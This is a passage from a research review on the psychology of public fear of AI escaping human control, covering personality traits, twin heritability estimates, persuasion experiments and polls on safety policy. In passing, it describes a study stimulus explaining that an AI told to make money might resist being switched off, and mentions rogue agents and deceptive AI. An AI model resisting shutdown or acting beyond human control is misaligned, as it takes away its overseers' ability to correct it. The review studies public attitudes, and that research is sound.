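Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) measured these traits in 298 Americans, about two-thirds of them men, from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It used twelve statements to measure their general attitude to AI. *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese test of another attitude scale, scored positive and negative attitudes to generative AI separately. Its p-values suggest a sample of close to 4,000 people.

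The table gives the correlations.

| Trait | US: positive attitude | Japan: positive attitude | Japan: negative attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 (ns) | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 (ns) | 0.09 | −0.02 (ns) |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| Neuroticism | −0.07 (ns) | −0.17 | 0.14 |

Agreeableness is the most consistent predictor. Its coefficient in the American sample was 0.27, controlling for the other traits, age and sex. Stein and colleagues suggest that agreeable people are more trusting, which helps them accept a technology that is hard to understand and whose makers people don't always trust.

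The weak results for neuroticism are more surprising, because one might expect anxious people to worry about AI too. The American correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.11, so it is compatible with the Japanese one, but even in the Japanese data neuroticism accounts for only 3% of the differences in attitude. An anxious temperament therefore seems unlikely to be the main source of the general worry about AI that people show across different questions.

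*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* measured how far people saw ChatGPT as a danger to humanity, which is closer to fear of catastrophe. Less extraverted women were more likely to see it that way. Extraversion hardly mattered for general attitudes in the United States or Japan, so it may predict fear but not dislike. But the study tested several traits against several attitudes, in women and men separately, so the link could be due to chance. People can also think ChatGPT is dangerous because of what its users do with it, without fearing a loss of control.

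### Conspiracy mentality and the Dark Triad

Stein and colleagues also measured conspiracy mentality, the general tendency to believe that hidden groups control events. Participants rated their agreement with five statements, including one that many important things happen that "the public is never informed about". People who agreed more had more negative attitudes to AI (β = -0.22). Adding this trait to age, sex and the other personality measures raised the explained variance in attitudes by four percentage points, to 14%, or about 11% after correcting for the number of predictors.

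None of the five statements mentions AI, so the result isn't just one opinion of AI predicting another. Distrust probably explains it, since someone who believes that governments and companies secretly work against the public has good reason to dislike a technology that would help them do it. That would be a fear of misuse, and the person might well expect the conspirators to keep the AI under control. Whether conspiracy mentality also predicts fear of AI escaping everyone's control is an open question.

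The Dark Triad consists of three traits: Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), psychopathy (callous, impulsive behaviour) and narcissism. Together they explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance in attitudes to AI. People higher in psychopathy liked AI slightly less (r = -0.12, barely significant), but they also tended to be less agreeable (r = -0.50), which could account for the correlation.

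The traits may also have opposing effects on attitudes toward AI. A manipulative person might value AI as a tool but also worry that AI surveillance will expose the manipulation. Other research has linked the Dark Triad with how people judge the risk of highly intelligent, deceptive AI, but only among those who said they knew about machine learning. Those judgments are much closer to concern about losing control than general attitudes are, so the weak results for general attitudes don't establish whether the Dark Triad predicts that concern.

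### Believing that AI is plotting

Belief in conspiracies about AI is narrower than conspiracy mentality. Half the statements in the first survey in *Suspicious of AI?* described AI itself as the plotter, for example by gathering information to control humanity. Agreeing with such a statement is already close to fearing a takeover, so the belief can't sensibly explain the fear. This research is more useful for understanding what makes people suspect AI.

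Among the 300 Americans in that survey, people who thought AI could operate without human help believed more in AI conspiracies (r = 0.32), while people who thought its interests matched those of humans believed in them less (r = -0.19). Belief in these conspiracies was not significantly related to how intelligent people thought AI was (r = 0.09).

Three experiments then tested whether perceived autonomy causes suspicion. In the first, 400 people read about a shopping app's recommendation system that either needed instructions from users or worked without them. Belief in conspiracies about the system averaged 3.74 out of 7 for the autonomous version and 2.83 for the version that needed instructions, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The effect was smaller in the other two experiments, at 0.35 standard deviations for a banking chatbot and about 0.4 when the researchers repeated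 the shopping experiment with 797 people in the United States and China.

These effects are larger than most links between personality and attitudes to AI. They show that suspicion depends heavily on which AI people have in mind, as well as on who they are. But the description of the autonomous shopping system also raised possible privacy invasion, so readers may have reacted partly to surveillance. Even the more suspicious groups averaged below the midpoint of the scale.

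### Uncertainty and a sense of control

One might expect people who feel they have little control over their lives to fear losing control to AI. Psychologists use the term "locus of control" for a person's beliefs about what controls their life. People with an internal locus think their own actions largely determine what happens to them, while people with an external locus credit fate or other people.

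Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *From Locus of Control to Fear*, tested this in a July 2023 survey of 1,849 Arabic-speaking adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. They also measured intolerance of uncertainty, which is difficulty coping with unclear or unpredictable situations. Its two parts are worry about the future and a tendency to freeze when things are unclear.

| Trait | Correlation with fear of robots and AI |
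|---|---|
| Worry about an uncertain future | 0.24 |
| Freezing under uncertainty | 0.20 |
| External locus of control | 0.11 |
| Internal locus of control | 0.04 (ns) |

Intolerance of uncertainty was the better predictor. Part of the reason may be that two questions measured external locus of control, and people answered them inconsistently (Cronbach's alpha = 0.45). Inconsistent measurement weakens a correlation, and a standard correction divides by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

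$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\alpha_x\,\alpha_y}}$$

The fear scale had an alpha of 0.77, so correcting for measurement error raises the correlation for external locus of control from 0.11 to about 0.19 (0.11/√(0.45 × 0.77)). The same correction raises the correlation for worry about the future from 0.24 to 0.30. Poor measurement makes the correlation for locus of control look smaller than it is, but probably doesn't explain why it is the weaker predictor.

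People who felt in charge of their lives (an internal locus of control) were slightly more worried about the future (r = 0.17), perhaps because they felt responsible for preparing for it. This worry may have offset the confidence that a sense of control can also bring, which would explain why an internal locus made no overall difference to fear of AI.

The sample was far from typical, since participants passed the survey link on to people they knew, their average age was 21, and three-quarters were women. The study also used Liang and Lee's fear scale, which mostly covers fears other than loss of control, so people who hate uncertainty might score highly because they fear for future jobs.

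In a representative sample of 2,254 Americans, Mays, Lei and colleagues (2021, *AI as a boss?*) found that locus of control was strongly associated with comfort with AI, both as a peer and as a superior. Like the Threats of AI scale, though, the study concerns handing decisions to a machine rather than a machine escaping control.

### Respect for authority and victim sensitivity

The twin study by Tan and colleagues is the most useful for separating the two kinds of attitude because it measured several attitudes in the same people. The participants, 324 twins aged 25 to 35 from Beijing, completed the AI Anxiety Scale, including the "sociotechnical blindness" part, half of which is about runaway AI. They also rated how much robots frightened them personally and how much they worried about robots' effects on society.

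Personal fear of robots, such as feeling nervous around one, had almost no correlation with anxiety about AI escaping control (r = 0.03).

Tan and colleagues compared these attitudes with two traits. Victim sensitivity is a readiness to resent unfair treatment. They measured it with ten statements, including one about being bothered when others receive something that ought to be one's own. Respect for authority is the moral importance a person gives to order, tradition and hierarchy. In the table, the first figure is the correlation across all the twins, and the figure in brackets comes from repeatedly drawing one twin at random from each pair.

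| Trait | Personal fear of robots | Worry about robots in society | Anxiety about runaway AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim sensitivity | 0.15 (0.25) | 0.13 (0.11) | 0.06 (0.15) |
| Respect for authority | −0.03 (−0.03) | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.23 (0.33) |

Respect for authority was linked to anxiety about runaway AI but not to either attitude to robots. The link is therefore unlikely to come from some people agreeing with every statement, since they would have agreed with the statements about robots too. Tan and colleagues suggest that people who value hierarchy see an AI that makes its own decisions as a threat to the social order. This explanation fits fear of losing control well, because an AI that disobeys upsets the hierarchy between humans and their tools.

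This result seems to conflict with Kiss and Rosa-García's suggestion that deference to authority makes people more willing to accept AI. Both could be true if deferential people accept AI that the authorities promote but fear AI that obeys nobody. The correlation of 0.23 explains only about 5% of the differences in anxiety.

The results for victim sensitivity are less clear. Its correlation with personal fear of robots (0.15) was statistically significant and its correlation with anxiety about runaway AI (0.06) was not, but the difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance. Several of the correlations from resampling one twin per pair are also about 0.1 higher than those from the full sample, although the two methods should give about the same result on average. Victim sensitivity may be modestly linked to fear of robots, and the evidence for a link to anxiety about runaway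 AI is weaker.

### How twins give an estimate of heritability

Tan and colleagues also estimated how much genes contribute to the similarity of these attitudes within families. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, more similar attitudes between identical twins are evidence of genetic influence.

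The method divides the differences between people into three shares. One comes from genes (a²), one from the environment that twins share, such as their parents and home (c²), and the rest from everything else, including individual experience and measurement error. The expected correlations between twins are then

$$r_{\text{identical}} = a^2 + c^2, \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + c^2$$

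Subtracting the second from the first leaves half of a², so

$$a^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

This share is called heritability. For example, if identical twins correlated at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.30, heritability would be 40%, and the shared environment would account for another 10%.

For anxiety about runaway AI, the published correlations are 0.43 for 98 pairs of identical twins and 0.09 for 64 pairs of fraternal twins. Tan and colleagues report a heritability of 28%, but doubling the difference between the correlations gives 68%. The 68% figure can't be right, because genes alone would then make identical twins correlate at 0.68 or more.

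The published figures probably measure the reliability of a pair's average score, which is higher than the correlation between one twin and the other. This would explain why the confidence interval for fraternal twins, -0.51 to 0.45, is far too wide for an ordinary correlation in 64 pairs. Dividing each figure R by 2 - R converts it to an ordinary correlation, about 0.27 for identical twins and 0.05 for fraternal twins.

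Even these correlations don't fit the formula neatly. They imply a heritability of 45% and a shared environment of -18%. A share can't be negative, so the statistical model sets the shared environment to zero. The correlation between identical twins is then an estimate of heritability, and the model's estimate, 28%, is close to that correlation.

### Why the 28% is fragile

The 95% confidence interval for the heritability is wide, from 9% to 46%. If the model allows for effects of shared environment, the interval runs from 0% to 46%.

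Tan and colleagues compared three simpler models with the full one. The p-values in the table come from tests of whether each simpler model fits significantly worse. BIC measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for complexity, and lower is better.

| Model | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else | p | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes, no shared environment | 28% | – | 72% | 1.00 | −721.5 |
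| Shared environment, no genes | – | 18% | 82% | 0.105 | −718.8 |
| Neither | – | – | 100% | 0.017 | −718.4 |

The data count against the last model, so twins probably resemble each other in this anxiety. But the evidence for genes is only modest, because the model with shared upbringing and no genes also passes the usual test, and its BIC is less than three points worse than the genetic model's.

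Identical twins were more similar than fraternal twins, but the difference could be chance. The published p-value is below 0.001, but that calculation appears to have counted individual twins instead of pairs, which doubles the apparent sample size. Counting pairs and using the converted correlations gives a p-value of about 0.08.

The assumption that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar surroundings could also fail. Identical twins may spend more time together as adults, talk more about the news and end up with the same opinion of AI, and the method would count that similarity as genetic.

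A heritability of 28% would mean that genes account for 28% of the differences in fear among young adults in Beijing, not 28% of any one person's fear. The same genes could account for a larger or smaller share of the differences elsewhere. The estimate also wouldn't imply that there are genes for fear of AI in particular. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the genes might influence a general negativity that also affects how people see governments or strangers.

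They also estimated that genes account for half of the link between this anxiety and respect for authority. The estimated correlation between the genetic influences on the two was 0.46, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 1.00. By BIC, a model with no family influence was slightly better than the genetic one, so the genetic explanation is much less well established than the link itself.

### When one fear of AI predicts another

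*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* seems to show that psychology explains far more of people's AI anxiety than background does. In its survey, age, sex, marital status, employment and AI use explained 8.3% of the variance in general AI anxiety. Adding five psychological measures raised this to 51.2%.

But three of those five measures are themselves worries about AI: "technoparanoia" (for example, that AI secretly monitors society), fear of losing jobs to AI, and sociotechnical blindness. The questions for the last two came from the AI Anxiety Scale, as did those for general AI anxiety. The result largely shows that people who are anxious about AI in some ways are anxious about it in others.

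A simple calculation shows how much variance such overlap can explain. Suppose that every worry about AI correlates with every other at ρ, because all of them reflect the same general level of worry. Using k of them to predict one more then explains

$$R^2 = \frac{k\rho^2}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Using three worries as predictors and a correlation of 0.48, the average in the Clearer Thinking survey, gives an R² of 35%. None of the worries causes any other in this example, and the result does not explain why some people worry more than others.

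The published statistics also contradict each other. The study's F values, which test whether each set of predictors explains anything, correspond to about 4% and 29% of the variance, not the reported 8.3% and 51.2%. Interest in learning about AI correlates strongly and positively with anxiety (r = 0.61) but has a negative coefficient in the regression (β = -0.17), and its overlap with the other predictors is too small to reverse the sign.

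The study by Coelho and colleagues has a related problem. People who feared the singularity more had more negative attitudes to AI, but this reversed when the analysis controlled for general feelings about the singularity. Fear and general feelings overlap heavily (r = -0.58), so few people differ in one without also differing in the other.

Agreeableness, conspiracy mentality, intolerance of uncertainty and respect for authority avoid this circularity because they are measured with questions that don't mention AI. They explain much less of the fear of AI than the AI anxieties do.

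That regression did not include fear of a cybernetic revolt, which the survey measured separately with three statements, including one that AI may one day act against human control. The average score was 3.03 on a five-point scale, almost exactly neutral. People who feared a revolt more also tended to be more afraid of AI taking jobs (r = 0.42). Among AI users, those with at least six years' experience scored 0.6 points higher on fear of a revolt than those with a year or less, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The survey also asked about confidence in using technology, so the researchers could use the same data to test whether that trait predicts fear of a revolt.

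## Can an experience or a message change concern?

Alarming headlines and articles can make people view AI more negatively, at least for a few minutes, while a short conversation with a chatbot seems to make little difference. These findings come from experiments, which, unlike most surveys, can show cause and effect. But few of the experiments directly measured concern about losing control to AI, and none tested whether the change lasted.

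### What random assignment adds

Let C¹ be how concerned a person would be after using a chatbot, and C⁰ how concerned the same person would be without using one. Nobody can observe both, so a survey compares users with non-users:

$$E[C^1\mid \text{user}] - E[C^0\mid \text{non-user}] = E[C^1 - C^0\mid \text{user}] + \big(E[C^0\mid \text{user}] - E[C^0\mid \text{non-user}]\big)$$

E stands for the average over a group. The first term on the right is the effect of using a chatbot. The part in large brackets is the difference there would be between the two groups even if nobody used a chatbot. If worried people avoid chatbots, that part is negative, and users will look calmer even if chatbots don't reduce worry. When researchers assign chatbot use at random, worried people are as likely as calm people to end up in either group, so this part is zero on average.

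One group can still end up with more anxious people by chance. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between their averages is about 0.2 standard deviations (1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/200)). An experiment of that size has only a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is roughly the gap between women and men in Palm and colleagues' survey.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

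Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano tested the effect of talking to a chatbot in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that they recruited 402 US residents online in June 2023 and randomly split them into two groups. One group talked to ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before answering a questionnaire, and the other answered it straight away. The questionnaire included the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world", which is about the closest this research comes to measuring fear of losing control.

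The chatbot conversation made no significant difference to attitudes, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by a company that sells AI services. The one exception was that people who had just used a chatbot were less interested in talking to another. The study compared many answers, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

In NORC's poll, daily AI users and people who had never used AI differed in pessimism by about 0.9 standard deviations, if opinions follow a bell curve. With two equal groups, Guingrich and Graziano would probably have noticed if ten minutes of chatting had produced even a third of that gap. But ten minutes is much less than daily use, and some people in the comparison group had presumably tried ChatGPT before. The experiment therefore tested the effect of one more conversation, and months of use could still change people's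 minds.

Talking to a chatbot can reduce fear of that chatbot and of familiar uses such as medical AI without affecting more speculative fears. This makes sense, because a polite answer about holiday plans is little evidence of whether a far more capable system would obey its operators.

The personality results partly match those of other studies. People who were more agreeable, had better social skills or higher self-esteem, or liked dealing with technology had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Lonelier and more neurotic people had less favourable views. Random assignment doesn't help to explain these links because it didn't apply to personality. Loneliness could make people gloomier about AI, or a gloomy outlook could affect both loneliness and views of AI.

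Most participants disagreed that AI would take over the world. OwnYourAI reports an average of 3.40 out of 7 for the takeover and doom statements, a little below the midpoint. These responses date from June 2023, before AI agents were in wide use, so they are poor evidence of how many people hold this fear now.

### Longer descriptions and alarming headlines

In Clearer Thinking's experiment, 200 people read one sentence about each of 16 concerns, and 203 read the same sentences, each followed by a longer description with examples. The description of superintelligence, for instance, explained why an AI told to make money might resist being switched off, and ended with the possible death of all life on Earth. On a scale from 0 to 4, average concern was 0.14 points higher among people who read the longer descriptions.

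Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference is too strong. Given the standard deviation of about 0.93 worked out earlier, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about -0.04 to 0.32. The true effect could be zero, or it could be larger than the quarter-point gap between women and men in the same survey. The experiment would have needed about 1,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 points.

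Travis M. offers three explanations for the small effect: people already had settled views, they were already too concerned to become much more so, or their concern depends on values as much as on facts. The second is doubtful because half the participants averaged 2.63 or less out of 4, which left plenty of room for an increase. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, and even the one-sentence description of superintelligence mentioned possible harm to humanity, so the result shows only how much the details add to a brief warning.

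Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did include a group that read nothing. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom. The other participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

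The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% level three or four of them would look significant by luck.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
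|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading five headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the effect was about half as large relative to the scale's range, and it was no longer significant after the correction.

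For the capability question, readers rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be able to cause, each problem. These ratings aren't quite measures of concern, because a reader could come to think that AI is more powerful without feeling more worried.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Most of the effects in the table point toward greater concern about harms that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation, among people who read the existential headlines. This is the opposite of what critics would expect when they argue that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from those immediate harms. The exception is the second experiment, where these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and it didn't reappear in the third experiment.

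The two experiments' estimates differ by more than chance would easily explain, since each has a standard error of at most about 0.15. Half of the second sample was British, so the headlines may have worked differently there. Participants also rated only one randomly chosen harm of each kind in the second experiment, but rated all of them in the third. The two effects average about -0.15, which is compatible with no distraction or a small amount.

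Although warnings of catastrophe did not distract readers from AI's immediate harms, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they could still affect research funding and regulators' attention, which an experiment on newspaper readers can't measure. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to immediate harms has not fallen as talk of existential risk has grown, and in some cases has risen.

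The same experiments help with a question left open about crime victims, whether a frightening experience makes people more worried about AI in general or only about similar dangers. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability for existential harm, and raised ratings of its capability for immediate harm by about half to two-thirds as much. This result falls between the two possibilities, but it is only suggestive, because the effect on immediate harm was clearly significant in just one experiment, and immediate harms include bias and job losses as well as misuse.

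For victims of AI misuse, the question is the reverse, whether concern about misuse spreads to AI's other risks. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closer to testing this. Among people who read about the deceptive use of AI in elections, 38% supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who did not. Reading about one kind of misuse can evidently turn some people against AI as a whole. But they may support a stop because it would end deceptive election material, not because they fear losing control of AI.

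### Longer texts and the words in them

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger warning than a few headlines in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 97 Americans extracts from three published articles on catastrophic risks from AI. The participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether humans might be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

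A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if the text changes people's views with how probable they are if it doesn't. Agreement that AI is good for society fell, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, which is overwhelming evidence of a change. Confidence that testing can make AI safe also fell, with a Bayes factor of 37. The result for loss of control was inconclusive.

The questions may explain this result. To avoid repetition, the researchers used different statements about loss of control before and after, and they didn't vary which set came first. If the second set happened to be harder to agree with, it would have hidden a rise in concern. The questions on safety testing have the same flaw. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so that result is the most convincing of the three.

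The test also compares the readers' answers only with their own earlier answers. Another 718 participants answered the same questions before and after reading neutral texts. Comparing their changes with those of the alarmed readers would remove the problem with the statements, and anyone could do this because Hou and colleagues have published the data.

The researchers also varied the wording of the neutral texts. Half of the participants who read these texts got versions that described AI as if it were a person, for example as something that thinks and makes decisions, and the other half got the same content in drier language. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. This included answers about loss of control when the researchers combined the texts about chatbots with those about recommendation systems. The result is weak evidence against the idea that people fear AI because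 they see it as having a mind, though a few pages of human-like wording may not be enough to make anyone see it that way.

In *Suspicious of AI?*, by contrast, people were clearly more suspicious of a shopping system that worked without instructions than of one that needed them. The two results are consistent if people react more to what an AI system can do than to the verbs used to describe it.

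### Arguments in person

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on surveys of a Harvard audience before and after an hour-long discussion in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

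| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

In all, 29 people raised their estimates and six lowered them. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 8,000 tries. So the audience's answers did shift upward, but the study had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel they should give a higher number. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper, so they were assessing their own event.

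Newcomers' estimates seem to have risen most. They started with estimates similar to everyone else's, so having more room to rise doesn't explain the difference. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People whose minds had just changed might have decided in hindsight that they had known little about the subject, which would produce the same pattern.

In a less formal test, however, the changes in people's answers were hard to distinguish from noise. *what happens if you present 500 people with an argument that* describes four small polls in which about 570 Americans in total read arguments that AI is dangerous and gave their probability of doom. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

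Many people probably have no fixed number in mind and make one up each time they answer. Random changes like these largely cancel out in an average, but they can hide a small effect unless the sample is large. The Harvard audience had given the subject more attention and had chosen to spend an evening on it.

### News of rogue agents

Real-world events are a weaker test than experiments because the whole population is exposed to the same news, leaving no comparison group. But they show what happens outside a questionnaire.

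Warnings about rogue AI agents spread between Quinnipiac University's polls of March and September 2026, but the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed. If each poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points, the change between them would have a margin of about five points, so the polls could have missed a modest rise. Good news, or useful experience with chatbots, could also have offset the warnings.

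The question's focus on daily life is a bigger weakness. Clearer Thinking found that 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. News of rogue agents could therefore have raised fear for society without changing expectations about daily life.

The September question about human survival would be a better measure, but Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for it. Other repeated questions suggest that specific fears can rise quickly, as concern about human extinction did in YouGov's polls and fear of job loss did in Quinnipiac's. The polls don't show what caused either increase, but both increases make it risky to infer that the public dismissed the warnings from one question whose answers stayed steady.

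Polling organisations could get better evidence of whether a sudden event changes concern by comparing people they happen to interview just before it with people they interview just after. The timing of the interview can partly substitute for random assignment, as long as the same kinds of people answer before and after the event.

### How long effects last, and for whom

All of these experiments measured views within minutes or hours of the experience. Fear after a crime often fades within a year or two, and the effect of five headlines probably fades much faster. Small effects can still build up if the messages keep coming. Suppose that each month's news raises concern by d, and that a share k of any rise survives to the next month. Concern then settles at a level higher than before by

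$$d + dk + dk^2 + \dots = \frac{d}{1-k}$$

If the news adds 0.1 standard deviations to concern each month and 60% of the rise carries over to the next month, the total rise levels off at 0.25 standard deviations. This assumes that the tenth warning works as well as the first, but people may get used to warnings.

A lasting effect also doesn't necessarily lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested how well messages mobilise people, which is a different goal from making them worry. The experiments on thinking about God failed to replicate, which is also a reason not to rely too heavily on any single result here.

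Almost nothing is known about whether messages affect women and men, believers and non-believers, or Democrats and Republicans differently. One reason is that detecting such differences takes a large sample. When researchers split a sample in half by some trait, the estimated difference between the effects in the two halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people. Clearer Thinking's experiment was too small to detect even the overall effect, but Hoes and Gilardi's public data might be enough for a first look at differences by sex and politics.

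Expertise is the only trait that shows hints of affecting how people respond to such messages. None of the ten self-described experts at Harvard became more worried, and among the technical experts in Field's survey, randomly assigned readings on AI safety raised concern only slightly and inconclusively. Most of Field's participants knew little about instrumental convergence, which makes it less likely that the readings had little effect because experts had already heard the arguments. The survey was also small. Even with two equal groups, the margin of error would have been nearly 0.4 standard deviations, so the survey could have missed an effect as large as the one headlines have on the public.

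## Does concern lead to support for safety policy?

People who see more danger in AI are much more likely to want governments to slow its development or ban parts of it. But milder rules are so popular that many unworried people support them too. Few voters treat AI as a top priority. Safety policy here means public rules meant to reduce severe harm from AI, such as mandatory standards, slowdowns, pauses and bans.

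### How much support is there?

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans surveyed favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI.

Support falls when the measure is more drastic. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% of respondents chose stopping work on powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports majority support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. People who would choose a slowdown from a list may still support a pause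 if a pollster asks only about that. Results also vary on whether AI is moving too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters thought so, compared with 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll.

Some people want safety standards without fearing for humanity. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 86% supported the standards. So at least 13% of adults supported them without voicing that concern, or about half of the remaining 27%.

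A poll on superintelligence measured something closer to fear of losing control. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

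These totals don't show whether expecting to lose control makes people oppose superintelligence. The share of voters who held both views could be anywhere from 19% (58 + 61 − 100) to 58%. Some opponents may have been thinking of jobs instead. A firm that sells communications advice also has some interest in results that make AI look like a political problem, although the figures are in line with other polls.

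### Perceived risk and trust

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of the link between concern and support for safety policy. It uses a survey of 1,099 American adults from May–July 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release.

Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with various statements. Three were about slowing AI development through regulation or public campaigns. Another three were about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and AI that can feel. Average support was 4.8 for slowing down and 4.7 for bans, both a little above the midpoint.

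The model predicts each person's support for a policy (S) from perceived risk (R), trust in government (G), trust in AI companies (C), trust in AI itself (A) and background traits:

$$S = \beta_R R + \beta_G G + \beta_C C + \beta_A A + \text{traits} + e$$

The coefficients are in standard deviations, and "ns" again marks those that are not statistically significant.

| Predictor | Support for slowing down | Support for bans |
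|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (ns) |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI down and for bans. Exposure to AI and traits such as age, sex and politics explained 6–8% of the variance in support. Adding three kinds of trust raised this to 28% for slowing down and 20% for bans, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%.

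The risk score can also reflect fears other than losing control to AI, though. It averages responses to four statements, only one of which mentions human extinction. The other three say that robots or AI may harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations, so someone who fears criminals with AI tools could agree with all three.

A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content could also inflate the link, but this tendency was probably weak on average. One statement supported government regulation to slow down AI, and another opposed it. Consistent answers to the two would add up to 8, while the averages, 4.90 and 3.40, add up to 8.30. On average, people therefore agreed too readily by only about 0.15 points per statement, though some may have done so much more than others.

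The survey questioned people only once, so it is hard to tell whether concern leads to support for policy or the other way around. Someone who already wants to ban advanced AI, perhaps for religious reasons, may be more willing to call it dangerous. In the experiment on deceptive election material, reading about misuse raised support for stopping AI. This is some evidence that information about a danger can change policy views, but the experiment did not test fear of losing control.

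### What trust in government does

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government favour regulation. This holds only when comparing people who have the same level of trust in companies and in AI. On a single question about trust in governments as part of the AI system, people with more trust were less supportive of slowing AI down (r = -0.28) and of bans (r = -0.20).

This is because people who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies (r = 0.68) and AI itself (r = 0.62), and those people see less need for restrictions. Trust in government goes with more support only after the model holds these other kinds of trust fixed. The coefficient also drops to 0.08 for both policies when the single question replaces the original three-question measure, which included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

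In a later and much larger survey, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as more of a risk agreed more that it requires regulation, but neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies made a significant difference. The surveys differ in countries, dates and questions, so the American finding on trust could still hold for Americans. Perceived risk is the more dependable predictor because it mattered in both surveys.

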